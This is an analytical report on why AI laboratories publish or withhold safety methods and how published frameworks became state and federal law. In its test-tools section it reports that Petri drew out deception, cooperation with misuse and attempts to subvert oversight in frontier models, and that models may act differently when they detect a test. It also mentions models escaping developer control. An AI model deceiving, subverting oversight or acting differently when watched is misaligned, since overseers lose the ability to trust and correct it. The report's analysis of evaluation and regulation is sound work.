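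Whether the firm adopts the technology early depends on how much it values later profits. If it values them little, it won't. If it values them somewhat more, it adopts early only when the technology is cheap, and the government correctly responds with a stricter rule. If it values them a great deal, it sometimes adopts early even when the technology is expensive. The government then can't tell whether the technology is cheap, so it occasionally imposes a rule that costs society more than it is worth.

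A laboratory's publications are open to the same doubt. If the laboratory would gain from a standard whether or not its method is cheap, a regulator should discount its claim that the method is cheap and give more weight to its having used the method on its own products and lost sales as a result. The regulator should still check the costs independently, because Denicolò shows that a firm can profit from that sacrifice even when the resulting rule isn't justified.

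Publishing the method makes it harder for the leader to recover the cost of adopting it early. In the invented example, the leader could raise its annual profit from 821.8 to 900 by switching the filter off, so running it costs 78.2 a year. If the leader runs the filter only to bring about a standard, it has to recover that money once the standard takes effect. With a secret method, it would earn 124 a year more under the standard than if neither laboratory had a filter, and would recover the cost of each year of early adoption in under eight months. With a published method, it would earn only 20.1 a year more and need almost four years. If the laboratories had equal costs, the leader would never recover the money, because its profit under the standard would be 860.4, less than the 900 it could have earned without the filter.

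So a leading laboratory that already uses a safeguard can gain from a rule that makes rivals bear the same cost, but that gain can't repay the cost of adopting the safeguard. If a laboratory has paid for a safeguard for years and then supports such a rule, it probably had some other reason to adopt it. That reason could still be self-interested, such as fear of lawsuits or a belief that business customers prefer a cautious supplier, though the example assumes that buyers don't care. A purely commercial plan is much more plausible when the rule costs rivals several times what it costs the leader.

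### What firms gain by giving technology away

Secrets often don't last. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, cite a survey of 100 American firms in which the economist Edwin Mansfield found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. They conclude that a firm can typically choose between secrecy and disclosure for about that long, and after that can only choose whether the disclosure is voluntary.

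A new law can easily take more than a year. If the leader's method leaks before the standard takes effect, the rival will pay 5 whether or not the leader published, and secrecy will only have made the standard less likely. Mansfield's survey dates from 1985 and covered ordinary industrial products, so an AI safety method could take more or less time to leak. A technique that researchers can describe in a sentence will probably spread faster than one that depends on a large private collection of dangerous questions.

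Harhoff and colleagues define "free revealing" as giving up all rights to a piece of information and letting anyone have it without paying the owner. Recipients may still have to spend money to use it, since they may lack equipment or related knowledge. This is why the rival in the invented example spends 5 on a published filter that costs its inventor 2.

An innovation that a firm reveals may become an informal standard and discourage other firms from developing their own versions. If the design suits the inventor's circumstances better than anyone else's, the inventor may keep a permanent advantage even after giving it away. For example, a laboratory could publish a filter that is cheap to run on its own type of model and expensive to run on others. The first version to appear is the most likely to spread, so firms may race to publish.

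IBM's experience with copper shows how a company can benefit from disclosing a method even when its rivals benefit too. IBM was the first to work out how to make computer chips with copper connections instead of aluminium ones, which improved the chips' performance considerably. It needed new manufacturing equipment, but suppliers would build that equipment only if they could sell it to the whole industry. Once IBM had established a lead, it began sharing information about its process with suppliers and competitors, but kept back the most sensitive details.

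Their model describes a firm that can keep an innovation to itself or reveal it to everyone, including a manufacturer who can improve it and sell the better version back. Revealing pays the innovator if:

γ < (μ − c/δ) / (α(1 + μ))

- δ (delta) is the value of the original innovation to its inventor.
- μ (mu) is the improvement the manufacturer adds, as a fraction of that value.
- c is the cost of adopting the improved version.
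- γ (gamma) runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the benefit that a competitor would also get.
- α (alpha) runs from 0 to 1 and is how much the innovator loses for each unit of benefit its competitor gets.

Suppose the manufacturer doubles the innovation's value (μ = 1) and adopting the improved version costs a quarter of the original value (c/δ = 0.25). If competition is moderate (α = 0.5), the innovator gains by revealing the innovation as long as the competitor gets less than 75% of the innovator's benefit. If competition is as strong as the model allows (α = 1), the limit drops to 37.5%. The competitor must also get more than 25%, or it won't buy the improved version and the manufacturer won't make it.

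In AI, outside researchers who find weaknesses in a published filter, or companies that sell improved versions of it, could play the manufacturer's role. But laboratories with similar products compete closely, and a filter built for one chatbot probably works reasonably well on another, so both considerations weigh against revealing the method. By this reasoning, without a standard, a frontier laboratory would need a lot of help from outsiders to gain from publishing.

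Harhoff and colleagues also consider two firms that have each developed a version of the same innovation. If one reveals its version and the manufacturer builds on it, the other has to buy a product that suits its competitor. Under some conditions, each firm therefore reveals its version to protect itself, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Two laboratories with different tests for dangerous abilities could be in the same position, each publishing mainly so that a regulator doesn't adopt the other's test.

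Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky (2012), in *Some like it free*, propose a reason for disclosure that involves neither standards nor improvements by others. They model two firms developing a valuable technology, where working faster costs more. The follower can develop its own version in parallel or wait and imitate the leader. The leader has the market to itself for longer if the follower waits. If the follower would otherwise develop in parallel, the leader can promise to share enough to make it prefer waiting.

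In slides on the work, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky illustrate the theory with the chip makers Intel and AMD. While Intel shared its designs, AMD waited and imitated them. When Intel stopped sharing, around the time of its Pentium chip, AMD began developing its own designs in parallel, which the two researchers say hurt Intel's profits. They list a statistical test of the theory as something still to do.

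This argument depends on both firms wanting the technology for its own sake. A rival that sees a safety filter as a pure expense isn't developing one, so the leader has no competing research to slow down. The argument fits better when a safety method also improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. It could also apply when both firms expect a standard, because publishing might discourage the rival from looking for a cheaper method that could leave the leader with the higher costs. The public might be worse off as a result, because if every developer copies one filter, anyone who finds a way around it can get past all of them.

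Disclosure can also change what a rival believes. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that announces a pending patent to influence how its follower competes now and what research the follower does later. A laboratory that publishes strong test results may similarly persuade a rival that the laboratory is well prepared for a strict standard, and that fighting the standard or trying to catch up isn't worth the money.

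None of these theories of disclosure to competitors includes a regulator, but Perlman's research on pesticides, *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), fills part of that gap. She finds that innovative American pesticide companies lobbied for stricter standards on their own less profitable products, and sought regulatory institutions that made it easier to eliminate competition from generic versions. To test her theory that companies get such results by choosing what scientific information to provide, she tracked changes in American standards for agricultural chemicals over two decades.

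Her work supports the assumption that evidence from a company can make a standard more likely, but companies can give evidence to a regulator without sharing it with competitors. In the invented example, the leader could raise the chance of a standard by showing its test results to the regulator in confidence, and the rival would still have to pay 10. This would be more profitable for the leader than publishing or staying silent.

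## Choosing what to release and on what terms

A laboratory that decides to publish must also decide how much to release. In the previous section's invented example, a standard was worth less to the leader when its rival could reuse more of the leader's method. A laboratory might publish the rule it follows, a test that shows whether a model needs a safeguard, or the safeguard itself.

The table lists seven releases, roughly in order of how much work they save a rival.

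| Release | What it is | Date and terms | What a rival must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Danger levels and the safeguards each one triggers | September 2023; public document | Tests, safeguards, and staff to run them |
| Model Spec (OpenAI) | Rules for how models should behave | May 2024; public domain since February 2025 | A way to train a model to follow the rules |
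| Claude's constitution (Anthropic) | Values and priorities, used in training | January 2026; public domain | Training system, computing power, checks on the result |
| Petri (Anthropic) | Software that tests models for misbehaviour | October 2025; open source | Access to its model, computing power, fixes for any faults |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | A model that checks content against a written policy | October 2025; Apache 2.0 licence | The policy, computing power, faster filters for heavy traffic |
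| SynthID Text (Google DeepMind) | An invisible mark in AI-written text | October 2024; Apache 2.0 licence | Control over how its model picks words |
| SynthID for images and audio (Google DeepMind) | An invisible mark in pictures and sound | Partnership with Google | An agreement with Google |

"Public domain" here means the Creative Commons CC0 licence, which lets anyone copy or change a text without asking. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software it covers.

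### Policies and thresholds

A rival that copies a frontier safety policy gets a list of duties but very little help in performing them. A developer that copies Anthropic's policy, for example, still has to design tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, build the filters and hire people to run both. That work costs more than writing the policy. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, even includes example frameworks.

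A laboratory can also announce a requirement long before it needs a method for meeting it. Anthropic reports that it activated the safeguards for its third safety level in May 2025, 20 months after it first published its policy. This was consistent with the policy, which required those safeguards only for models capable enough to need them. But in the meantime, a rival could learn what Anthropic expected of a careful developer without learning how to meet those expectations.

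A leader that publishes a safety policy may not raise its rivals' costs much, because each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. A rival can publish a similar document and spend little on carrying it out.

OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting such a policy. Anthropic's example may not be the main reason. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind, and four joined them later. That public promise may have influenced some of these companies more than Anthropic's policy did. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six signatories that had not published a framework, among them Mistral AI and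 Zhipu AI.

### Documents on how a model should behave

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution describe how a model is meant to behave, such as which requests it should refuse and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI put the Model Spec in the public domain with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and released the prompts it had used to test whether its models complied.

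A rival can copy the Model Spec without learning how to train a model to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out the exact training recipe for a behaviour because the recipe may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. OpenAI admits that its own models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind new rules and can't cover every situation in real use. It also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible. A rival that adopted the rules could adapt these scenarios to measure how well its own model follows them, but it would have to work out for itself how to improve the model.

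Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. A rival with its own training system could use the text in the same way. It might not suit every product, since *Claude’s Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialized models.

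Anthropic gave up little secrecy when it published Claude's full constitution in January 2026, because some of what it revealed was already public. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document about its values in late 2025, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed the document had been used in training. The release is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage, although the public-domain licence gave others a clear right to reuse the text.

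There is less evidence that rivals have used that right. According to The Verge, OpenAI said it chose the CC0 licence partly because "others in the industry" were already referring to the earlier Model Spec. Those others could be competitors or customers building products on OpenAI's models, and they may have referred to the document without training models on it.

Even if rivals don't copy these documents, the documents could raise a rival's costs if customers came to expect one. OpenAI argues that a public target for a model's behaviour helps people tell whether something the model does is a bug or a feature. A company that publishes a target can therefore be criticised when its model misses it, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids this criticism until a large customer or a regulator asks for a similar document.

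### Test tools

Petri automates part of a safety test. An "auditor" model simulates a scenario, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, which drew out several kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with human misuse and attempts to subvert oversight.

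A published test can affect a rival that never chose to use it. Anyone with ordinary access to the rival's model can run the test and publish the result. If the test finds a fault, the rival has to fix it or explain it to customers. Petri helps find such faults but does not repair them for the developer.

Outsiders may also struggle to run a fair test. Models often detect that a scenario is artificial and may behave differently as a result. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that reduces this problem by using the model's real system prompt (its developer's standing instructions) and the real software around it. An outside tester may not have either, so a rival that objects to a bad result might have to pay for a more realistic test itself.

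Whoever maintains a test has some influence over what counts as misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it has more practice with the tool than most competitors. If a regulator had adopted Petri while Anthropic still ran it, rivals could reasonably have complained that one of the companies being tested was writing the test.

In *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, Mitchell (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic said it made the transfer because independence from any laboratory would help others see the results as neutral and credible. Anthropic also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research.

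Evidence of use by rival developers is weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions an early use of Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI. This shows that a rival was willing to take part in a joint exercise, but not that OpenAI relies on Petri when deciding whether to release its own models.

### Working safeguards

A working safeguard saves a rival the most effort, and gpt-oss-safeguard is the release most like the published filter in the invented example. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two sizes of a model that checks whether a piece of content breaks a written policy and gives its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. Anyone can download the model, but users have to write or find the policy and pay for computing power.

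The approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. In biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content. Safety Reasoner then checks the model's answers against a detailed list of categories to decide how the system should respond. A laboratory that downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard would get a version of the reasoning step but would still need its own fast classifiers and categories of dangerous biology.

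The released model, gpt-oss-safeguard, did about as well as Safety Reasoner on a set of moderation examples from 2022, with no statistically significant difference between them. But OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. A rival that wanted a strong biological filter would probably have to collect those training examples itself.

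OpenAI has published some policies to go with the model, including a set on teen safety. It says these draw on its internal experience but don't reflect "the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards. So a competitor can use them as a starting point, but can't assume they would bring its own product up to OpenAI's level.

The early testers included the chat platform Discord and ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools and argues that closed systems concentrate risk. Their involvement is evidence of demand among people who moderate online content, but little evidence of whether another frontier laboratory would use OpenAI's model to guard its own models.

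There is clearer evidence that competitors have adopted SynthID, a watermark that hides a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Google DeepMind has offered SynthID on different terms for different media. It open-sourced the text version in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024) provides reference code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Google directs developers to a version ready for commercial use in Transformers, Hugging Face's AI software library.

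Other companies have adopted SynthID for images, video and audio through partnerships. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes an early partnership with Nvidia to watermark videos generated by a preview of Nvidia's Cosmos model. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) announced that the company would put the watermark in its images, and a July update extended this to audio. InfoQ (2026) also lists Kakao and ElevenLabs as adopters, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will join soon.

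OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain, instead of using the free text version of SynthID to comply with the European Union's AI Act. textGrain uses a secret key to influence the model's choice among plausible next words, and a detector with the same key can look for the resulting pattern. OpenAI says it chose textGrain because it wanted more control over the balance between making the mark easy to detect and keeping the model's answers varied, and because textGrain identified as much marked text as SynthID or more in OpenAI's own tests. Text watermarks are still imperfect. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, textGrain's initial detection rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish.

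OpenAI's decision suggests that rivals can benefit less from a free safeguard than its licence allows. A company with a large research staff may prefer to pay for a version that suits its own models. A small developer facing the same legal duty would be more likely to use the free one, so open-sourcing SynthID Text may help small rivals more than large ones.

OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source too, so that others can build on and improve it. If it does, developers will be able to choose between free watermarks from two competing laboratories. Each company also has reason to prevent the other's version from becoming the default, a possible motive for release that fits Harhoff and colleagues' analysis.

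Google has kept more control over SynthID for images and audio. Anyone can use its public detector, which recognises content from Google and its partners, but InfoQ reports that organisations must register with Google if they want early access to the detection service for their own software. If that detector became the usual place to check a picture, a developer without a partnership would be at a disadvantage even if its own watermark worked well. Whether the arrangement puts developers on equal terms or excludes some of them would depend on who can become a partner, what it costs and whether Google can end the agreement.

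### What laboratories hold back

The clearest omissions are parts of systems that laboratories have otherwise described publicly, such as OpenAI's training recipes and some of its internal policies. Unpublished research is harder to measure. Delaney and colleagues could count only published papers, so they also asked what incentives the three companies had to do each kind of work.

They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read titles and abstracts, and assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the closest of 11 research categories. Human feedback had the most papers, with 31, followed by interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) with 19, robustness to unusual inputs with 10 and safety evaluations with 9. No other category had more than three. Two categories had none, one of which was controlling models that may be pursuing aims their developers didn't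 intend.

Delaney and colleagues considered reputation, regulation and usefulness to the company's products as incentives. They expected little growth in three areas with few or no papers: small demonstrations of misbehaving models, risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Their paper counts stop at July 2024, so they don't describe current research. Petri, for instance, came out more than a year later.

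The paper counts are weak evidence of motive. A company that published only to burden rivals would release many tests and few defences, because tests expose rivals' faults while defences help rivals fix them. The three companies instead published almost equal numbers of papers on evaluations and robustness. However, the counts leave out any papers they withheld, and a robustness paper doesn't necessarily contain a defence that a competitor could use.

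Some reasons not to publish have nothing to do with competition. Attackers could use details of a safeguard to defeat it, and foreign governments could use research that makes models more capable. Writing a paper also takes time that researchers could spend on other work. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, but that some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private.

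Commercial reasons for withholding research received more attention in 2025. In April, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In July, Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that much of its safety work remained unpublished. These accounts suggest withholding is common, but they don't show how much of the withheld work would have made other companies' models safer.

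A laboratory has the most reason to keep a safety method secret when customers will pay for its results. Businesses will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions, so a laboratory that knows how to produce one has an advantage to protect. They have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes an engineered pandemic less likely, since most of the harm would fall on others. By this argument, a laboratory would lose few sales if it shared a method that prevents only catastrophes.

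Many methods, however, have commercial value and also reduce more serious risks. A technique that stops a model from secretly using a customer's computers for its own purposes would appeal to the customer, and might also prevent a much more dangerous kind of disobedience. Work on human feedback is similarly hard to classify, but the three companies published a good deal of it before August 2024 despite its commercial value. They may not have continued to do so, given later reports of tighter rules at Google DeepMind.

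### How much to give away, and who keeps control

A laboratory can publish a summary that persuades a regulator its safeguard works, or full instructions that let a rival build it. Publishing full instructions is harder to explain as an attempt to burden rivals, because it gives away much of the cost advantage that a standard could bring. The motive for publishing only a summary is more ambiguous, because the laboratory might be withholding details from attackers or from competitors.

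A laboratory that patents a method can publish it in full and still charge for its use. If a law required a patented filter, the leader could charge every rival that complied, or refuse some of them permission to use it. The Apache 2.0 licence guards against this by granting users the contributors' patent rights in the software, and OpenAI advertises gpt-oss-safeguard as free of "patent risk". CC0 grants no patent rights, which hardly matters for a description of good behaviour. If a laboratory used CC0 to publish a technical method, though, an official should ask for a separate promise about patents before requiring anyone to use it.

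The laboratory must also decide who can change the release later. Anthropic still writes its own scaling policy, which is now at version 3.4 and had a major rewrite in 2026. This is fine while the policy binds only Anthropic, but if a regulator applied it to everyone and accepted later changes automatically, Anthropic could revise its competitors' obligations to suit itself. Anthropic gave up this kind of control over one test, Petri, by transferring it to Meridian Labs. The transfer makes a plan to exclude rivals less plausible, although it also serves Anthropic's interests by making good results for Claude more believable.

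Private sharing is a compromise between publication and secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lets large developers exchange safety research without showing it to attackers. A small developer outside the group might learn about the resulting standard but not receive the method. If the standard then became compulsory, members could comply cheaply while the outsider would have to pay to develop the safeguard itself. This would put the outsider at a disadvantage even if every member had joined out of concern for safety.

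An official who suspects that a laboratory is withholding a safety method for commercial reasons can ask it to share the details in confidence, on reasonable terms and with proper security, with any developer that would be required to use the method. If the laboratory is withholding it only because of attackers, it should be able to accept some version of that offer. If it refuses while also asking for a law that would require the method, it should have to explain how its smaller competitors could comply.

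## How a laboratory's practice becomes a requirement

A laboratory that publishes a safety method commits at most itself to using it. Its rivals have to follow only when a legislature writes the practice into law, a standards body adopts it, a customer or insurer puts it into a contract, or a court decides that a careful developer would have used it. In the clearest case so far, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and within three years California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one.

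Resemblance alone doesn't prove copying. The evidence is much better when a lawmaker names a source or repeats its words.

### From one company's policy to a shared promise

Anthropic and METR, then called ARC Evals, published separate accounts of "responsible scaling policies" in the same month. In October 2023 the British government issued guidance that included "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it hoped to see from frontier developers. The similar wording suggests that officials probably borrowed the phrase, but they could have taken it from either organisation.

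At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies for managing severe AI risks by the next summit, in February 2025. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. Three leading laboratories had already published such policies. The other signatories were now expected to do the same by the deadline, though there was no penalty for missing it.

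The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies a way to show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the regulator another way. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting model developers and many others, so laboratories could propose their own practices but didn't control the result.

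Signatories to the Code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, the methods that developers of the models it covers generally accept as the best available. This matters to a laboratory deciding whether to publish, because a single company's new method could become part of the state of the art before any rival has adopted it.

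### California turns the promise into a duty

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have set up a state board to oversee developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. He then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and they reported in June 2025. California's law, SB 53, followed that report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the text to "more closely align" with the experts' recommendations.

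In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature also acknowledged the companies' practice as a source, stating that the major developers have already made publishing a frontier framework "an industry best practice". It added that not all developers report consistently or fully enough, and concluded that the state needs mandatory reporting. This documents the copying of a practice, but it is weaker evidence of copying from any one company's text, since the Legislature credited the major developers together and named none of them.

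The law defines a frontier AI framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

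- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous;
- the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one;
- how it reviews those safeguards before release;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft.

The first two items are the core of Anthropic's 2023 policy. The law also says that thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", which fits Anthropic's numbered safety levels. But OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also had several levels, so we can't tell from this wording where it came from.

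SB 53 uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish a short notice for each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The civil penalties section names only large developers.

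A rival with modest sales is exempt from most of SB 53. The legislature intended this, and wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The exemption makes the law poorly suited to keeping out newcomers. The rivals whose costs it can raise are large ones that had published nothing, or had published a policy and not followed it.

Even for them, the law's requirements are limited. The committee's analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A large rival has to write, publish and comply with a framework, but it can set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards. A rival without the biological filter from the earlier example could obey the law by publishing a framework that didn't promise one.

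The duty to comply with one's own framework affects the leader more than its rivals, because a laboratory that promises more has more ways to break the law. Before the law, a laboratory that broke its published policy suffered embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A laboratory can escape this risk by changing the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

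Anthropic replaced its commitment to hold back inadequately protected models in February 2026, the second month in which SB 53 applied. The timing fits this incentive but doesn't show that the law influenced the decision, and Jared Kaplan publicly explained the change by pointing to competitors. An official who wants to know whether such laws weaken voluntary promises could compare each company's frameworks from before and after 2026.

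The law also lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The developer must describe what kind of material it has redacted, explain why as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The requirement is therefore public while the method can stay secret, the combination that suited the leader best in the earlier two-laboratory example. But SB 53 doesn't require rivals to have an equally good method, which limits the leader's advantage.

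### Who shaped the final text

Anthropic supported SB 53, as did AI safety groups, labour organisations and others. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while three other business groups, including TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature made changes. The committee's analysis lists many concessions to the opponents. Earlier versions of the bill had a revenue threshold of $100 million and a maximum penalty of $10 million, and would have required large developers to have independent audits from 2030. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and moved risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public documents to confidential summaries.

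Anthropic, which supported the bill, got a milder law than the earlier draft. A laboratory that wants its practice to become compulsory has to overcome opposition from companies that would bear the compliance costs, and in California those companies won several concessions. The higher revenue threshold also complicates the charge that Anthropic used the bill against small competitors, because it exempted frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the framework duty. The analysis doesn't record which changes, if any, Anthropic requested.

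### How California's wording spread

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then used it to revise its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original with similar language from the California law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects.

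The amendments changed who has to comply. New York's first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended version keeps the computation threshold but defines a large developer by California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million.

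New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it (text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). A developer could describe an approach in a few general sentences, but under New York's wording it must explain what it actually does. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A new state office will have power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so New York's requirements could become more specific after the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

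Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as "modeled substantially after" the other two. The law encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that repeats SB 53 word for word. Illinois copied this wording from California's legislature, so it is not new evidence about whether the idea came from Anthropic.

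Illinois added an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. The audit makes it harder to publish a framework and then ignore it, but it will still be easier to pass for a developer that has made fewer promises.

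Copying can also fail. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same two thresholds as California and would have required a public safety plan. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

| Text | Stage at the start of December 2026 | Who must have a framework | Outside check |
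|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million annual revenue | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same two thresholds as California | Attorney general and a new state office |
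| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Attorney general and a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, under revision | Frontier developers with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Commerce Department, yearly audit, and licensed verifiers for the largest |

### The federal bill

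Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, using the same verbs in the same order as California's law. Its definition of a framework and most of its list of subjects are also almost identical to California's.

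The federal bill differs from California's law on which companies count as large. Under the bill, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold. The first has had $60 million in revenue over three years and spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI, so it would need a framework under the federal bill but not in California. The second earns $600 million a year from older products and has spent $300 million on AI over three years, so only California would require one.

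The spending test would apply to a well-funded newcomer before it has many customers. It is a reasonable measure of who might build a dangerous model, but it would also impose costs on the kind of rival an established laboratory has most reason to fear. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and spared start-ups. That is true of most start-ups, but the test could still apply to a laboratory that has spent a billion dollars and sold little, which is a start-up by some definitions.

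The bill would also let officials decide what a framework must contain, which California's law does not allow. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements and would review them at least once a year. Rivals could then be required to match a laboratory's published practice. For example, if the Under Secretary required every framework to include a biological filter that meets a certain test, a rival could no longer comply by describing a weaker approach.

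The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months. Its judgement would depend on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a broad question that would leave the verifier a lot of discretion.

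To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it intended to use. The independence rule would stop a laboratory from judging its competitors directly, but a verifier could still choose a benchmark that a laboratory had published. The verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not reported the problem, so it would have a reason to prefer methods that are well known and easy to defend. A leading laboratory's published test could therefore become a requirement even if no rule named it.

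Violating the bill's reporting section would cost up to $1 million, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost up to $30 million.

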